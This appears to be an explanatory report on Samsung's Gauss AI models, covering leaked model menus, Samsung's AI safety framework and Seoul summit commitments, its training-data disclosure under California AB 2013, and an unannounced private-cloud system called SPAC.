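TecStudio, which gives the fullest account of what SammyGuru found, reports that Personal Agent Core has a settings screen for choosing which model answers a request. The choices include Gauss 4 E2B, Gauss 3.8 3B, GaussA 26B-A4B and several versions of GaussA 30B, along with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini models. The hidden menu with Gemini Nano and Gemma is in Memory, and it includes Gauss 3.8 3B as well as Gauss 4 E2B.

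If the names follow the usual conventions, they give each model's size, which limits where it could run. Gauss 3.8 3B would need about 1.5 GB at 4 bits, like the 3-billion-parameter model on the S25. "E2B" usually means about 2 billion effective parameters, so Gauss 4 E2B should also fit on a phone. Memory's code supports this, since it checks whether a Gauss model file is on the device. GaussA 26B-A4B is almost certainly meant for a server, because it would need 13 GB at 4 bits, more than the entire memory of many flagship phones. Its Mixture of Experts design would reduce the computation it needs but not the memory.

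None of this shows that Samsung is about to release Gauss 4. According to TecStudio, SammyGuru believes Samsung's engineers use the list to compare how agents perform with different models. Only Samsung's system apps have permission to open the settings screen. Some of the outside services on it have a field for an access key, which suits a developer better than an ordinary phone owner. The numbered GaussA versions run from 0.5 to 0.9, and developers usually give such numbers to unfinished software. If a name on the list meant a coming release, Samsung would also be about to offer its customers a choice of several Claude and GPT models, which is hard to believe.

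Samsung shares two model labels with Google's Gemma 4 family, E2B and 26B-A4B. Two matches are less likely to be a coincidence than one, but Samsung could have trained its own models to the same sizes, perhaps to make them easy to compare with Google's. To show that Gauss 4 derives from Gemma, someone would have to compare the weights or get an answer from Samsung.

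## What has Samsung promised on safety and data protection, and does it cover Gauss?

In the November 2023 press release that introduced Gauss, Samsung said its AI Red Team was working to remove security and privacy problems at every stage, from data collection to the finished output. The team attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses. Samsung did not say whether the team had tested Gauss or what it had found.

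Samsung has since published a safety framework, a page on AI ethics and a summary of its training data, none of which names Gauss. The framework and the data summary very probably apply to the small models on Galaxy phones. Samsung has promised much less about the larger models its employees use.

### The AI Safety Framework

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework*, a five-page document from February 2025, deals with on-device AI in consumer electronics. It has two main parts.

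The first is data and model governance. Before collecting data, staff specify what they need and assess its risks and quality. They then monitor the collection, verify the result, register the dataset and give it a "data card" to keep track of it. Models have similar records, called model cards, and staff check each model against a list of safety principles.

The second part is evaluation and red teaming. Evaluators use public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to measure faults such as toxic language, bias and untruthful answers. Both these tests and the red team's attacks go through four phases.

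1. **Planning:** The evaluators meet the model's developers, decide which threats matter and set the scope of the tests.
2. **Analysis and design:** They choose the benchmarks and some other models for comparison, while the red team studies the system and designs its attacks.
3. **Evaluation and testing:** They run manual and automated tests. The red team works in a separate environment so that it can't disrupt the live product, and the developers receive interim reports.
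4. **Operation and maintenance:** After the final report, the developers pick a remedy, such as retraining the model or deploying a safer one, and the evaluators plan a second assessment.

This is a sensible routine for a model that corrects emails, but it has no pass mark, so a model could be safer than the others it is compared with and still be too unsafe to release. Samsung also does not say that the second assessment must happen before a product goes on sale.

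Samsung writes that "each AI model" undergoes a safety assessment, but the document is about on-device AI. It should therefore cover the 3-billion-parameter model on the Galaxy S25, which is probably a version of Gauss. As written, it does not cover Gauss2 Balanced or Supreme, which run on servers and are presumably more capable.

### Who is responsible

The AI Strategy Team runs the framework with other departments and updates the procedures when laws change. According to Samsung's web page *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, last updated in June 2026, the team also belongs to the AI Governance Council, along with Samsung Research and the compliance team. The council oversees AI development and reports important issues to the AI Strategy Committee, which the CEO chairs. Samsung has two CEOs, Tae Moon Roh and Young-Hyun Jun, and the page does not specify which one chairs the committee.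 In its sustainability report, Samsung (2026) lists the council among the management bodies whose discussions go to the board of directors "as needed".

Samsung Research thus helps oversee the models it develops. Samsung names no outside member of the council and does not say whether the council or the AI Strategy Team can stop a release.

The same web page describes "AI safety diagnostic processes" for generative AI, which include the work of the Red Team. These processes cover induced malfunctions, misuse of a model's output, leaks of personal information, harmful content, bias and dangerous information. Samsung does not restrict them to on-device models, so if it has tested the large Gauss models for safety, it probably did so through these processes. Samsung's appliance business also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate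 covers AI in home appliances, not Samsung Research's work on Gauss in general.

Samsung does not appear to have published a safety evaluation or a model card for any version of Gauss. Many AI developers release model cards with their models so outsiders can see what a model is for and where it fails. Samsung has standard forms for model cards but treats the cards as internal records.

### Two promises made in Seoul

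In May 2024, Samsung signed two voluntary agreements, one day apart, at the AI summit in Seoul. They are easy to confuse, and in its own account Samsung mentions only the less demanding one.

On 21 May 2024, Samsung and 15 other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Samsung published its framework that month, but it has little in common with what the companies had promised.

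| The commitments ask for | Samsung's framework has |
|---|---|
| A focus on severe risks | Toxicity, bias, truthfulness, reliability, privacy and attacks on the model |
| Thresholds above which a risk is intolerable, with examples and reasons | No thresholds |
| A promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | No such promise, though developers may retrain a model or choose a safer one |
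| Strong security for unreleased model weights | General measures for securing data |
| An explanation of what part outsiders play, if any | No mention of outside evaluators |

One such threshold might be the point at which a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches that point, and outsiders can later check whether it did so. Samsung's framework contains no comparable commitment for outsiders to check.

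The nonprofit METR, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, keeps a list of the companies' policies. In an early 2025 footnote, METR (2025) counted Samsung among the companies that had published "similar documents" in response to the commitments. METR's later *Frontier AI Safety Policies* puts Samsung outside the main list and notes that it has published an on-device framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). One was Naver, Samsung's Korean partner in earlier AI projects.

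Only nine of those twelve policies contain capability thresholds. METR includes the Canadian company Cohere, which has neither thresholds nor conditions for halting development or deployment. So the missing thresholds alone probably didn't keep Samsung off the main list. The narrow scope of Samsung's framework is a more likely reason.

The companies on the list did not do especially well either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept.

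The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories in February 2025. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. The group's announcement lists Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten but does not give Samsung's grade. Samsung was very probably one of the ten, since its framework has no thresholds.

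Samsung says on its ethics page that announcing the framework, among other steps, fulfilled its commitments under the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which it signed on 22 May with 13 other companies. The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate agreement. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) calls for internal policies for identifying risks, feeding evaluation results back into development, and responding to safety incidents. It also covers investment, help for small companies, and access to AI for disadvantaged groups. The pledge requires no thresholds, and Samsung's framework meets its risk management provisions reasonably well, at least on paper.

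But the pledge sets no deadline and does not require signatories to publish a framework. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung made a day earlier, require a published framework by a set date, and Samsung published its framework in the month it was due. The pledge's signatories also promised to develop AI "in line with" several other initiatives, including those commitments, so citing the pledge does not free Samsung from them.

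### Is Gauss a frontier model?

Samsung could argue in its defence that the Frontier AI Safety Commitments do not cover Gauss. They apply only to "frontier AI", which they define as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If Gauss falls short of that, Samsung had no model to which the thresholds would apply.

Gauss is very probably less capable than the leading commercial models. Samsung published no comparison of Gauss2 with them and now offers them to its own employees, and the models on its phones are tiny by current standards. It would be odd to demand a plan against biological weapons for a model that suggests replies to text messages. This fits Samsung's AI ethics principles, in which the company promises risk prevention "in proportion to the level of risks".

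Samsung does not appear to have argued publicly that Gauss is well below the frontier. It could easily have done so, shown the test results, and explained what would change if a later model caught up. The US start-up Magic published a policy with illustrative thresholds and promised detailed tests before it deployed a frontier coding model. METR has drafted an example framework for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier.

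The defence also doesn't explain why Samsung signed, since it had shown Gauss six months earlier and knew roughly how good it was. Perhaps it expected to build a frontier model later, or did not want to be absent from a summit in its home country. The risk from today's Gauss models is probably low, but Samsung has left outsiders to judge that.

### The training-data summary

On 1 January 2026, Samsung published a summary of the data used to train its generative AI, meeting the deadline set by California's AB 2013. This law, passed in 2024, requires developers to describe their training data on their websites. It lists twelve items (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024), and Samsung's summary covers them in the same order.

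Samsung says it has trained its generative AI on about 1 trillion "data points", without defining the term. A trillion would be a modest amount for a language model today if each data point is a token, but enormous if each is a whole document or picture. Samsung probably means tokens, but it also trains image models, so the total may mix units. The law does not define a data point either, and it allows developers to give a general range.

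Samsung says some of the datasets "may include personal information", which it takes steps to reduce "where applicable and/or appropriate". They may also include copyrighted material and aggregated consumer information. Samsung does not say whose personal information the datasets may include, or whether it trains on what Galaxy users type into AI features. The law requires the "sources or owners" of the datasets, but Samsung names only broad categories, such as publicly available data.

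The summary almost certainly covers at least some Gauss models. It excludes third-party AI, and Samsung says it began collecting the data and using it in development in 2023, the year it built Gauss. The functions it lists, such as translation, summaries and image editing, also match Gauss's. But the law applies only to systems available to the public, so Samsung had no duty to describe models that only its own staff use. Its coding assistant, trained on internal code, may well fall outside the summary.

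The law requires new documentation before each new public system or substantial change, so Samsung could have to disclose more if it releases a new Gauss model on phones and the law survives. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported in March that a judge had refused to suspend it during the case. By July the dispute had reached a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, filed a brief in favour of transparency, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

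### Device or cloud

Samsung tells Galaxy owners that they can choose whether Galaxy AI processes data on the device or in the cloud. A switch labelled "Process data only on device" in the phone's Galaxy AI settings controls this. When the owner turns it on, features that need a server stop working or lose some functions.

Users must often choose between using the cloud and doing without a feature. According to a Samsung support page cited by 林 (2026) in *三星測試版現私有雲線索，Galaxy AI資料上雲怎麼管？*, translation and suggested photo edits are examples of on-device processing, while summaries, spelling corrections, automatic formatting and image editing run in the cloud. The division varies by phone and software version, which may explain why Samsung's engineers describe text correction and summaries running on the S25 itself.

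For cloud features, users have to trust Samsung's word. In the Photo Editor app, for instance, Samsung states that a picture will be sent to servers for processing but that it will not store the picture. Samsung also warns that different terms may apply to AI features from other companies. The switch that controls where processing happens does not show whether a feature uses Gauss or another company's model.

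### SPAC, the unannounced private cloud

Samsung may be preparing a stronger guarantee. On 26 November 2026, *Samsung is working on a private cloud for Galaxy AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) described a system called SPAC in the first test version of One UI 9.5. Samsung has not announced SPAC or explained its name. The code was in four apps, including Photo Editor and Smart Capture. SPAC closely resembles Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 to process AI requests on its servers without being able to read them.

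SPAC appears to combine four protections.

The first is a relay run by an outside company. The phone encrypts a request and sends it through the relay to Samsung's server, so Samsung can read the request without seeing where it came from. The outside company can see where it came from but cannot read it. This works only if the two companies do not pool their records. It also can't hide a name or address that the user types into the request.

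Before sending anything, the phone checks that the server is running genuine, unmodified software. Without this check, a hacker or dishonest employee could install a version that copies every request.

Genuine Samsung software could pass this check and still store requests. SPAC therefore seems to record the server software in a log that nobody can secretly alter, which would stop Samsung from giving some users a different version. Apple goes further and lets outside researchers inspect its software and compare it with the logged version. Siddiqui calls Samsung's log "public-style", but it is not yet clear whether outsiders will be able to read it.

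Finally, the phone receives anonymous one-time passes. A server has to turn away people who are not Galaxy users, but an ordinary login would reveal who was asking, which the relay is meant to hide. A pass proves that the request comes from a Galaxy user without showing which one.

The code also contains an "unattested" mode that skips some of the checks. Siddiqui thinks it may be for internal testing only, which is plausible in unfinished software. If it stayed in the final version, users would need to know when it was on.

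A day later, Siddiqui (2026), in *We tested Samsung's private Galaxy AI cloud on One UI 9.5 beta*, reported getting SPAC to work on a Galaxy S26 Ultra. The test used AI select, which can turn on-screen text into a calendar entry, on a list of Lollapalooza music festivals. The normal version called the event "Course Reservation" and mixed up several locations. With SPAC, the phone took a few seconds longer and entered the correct title, date and venue for the Mumbai festival, but ignored the other four on the list. The phone did not look up Samsung's AI server directly, as expected if a relay stood between them. The test could not show whether the server handled the data as the code suggests.

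SPAC, Samsung's most ambitious privacy system, may not involve Gauss. For AI select, the code offers two models, Google's Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Siddiqui's test requested Qwen. The code in the four apps also refers to FLUX.2, an image model from another outside developer. Samsung could add Gauss after this test version.
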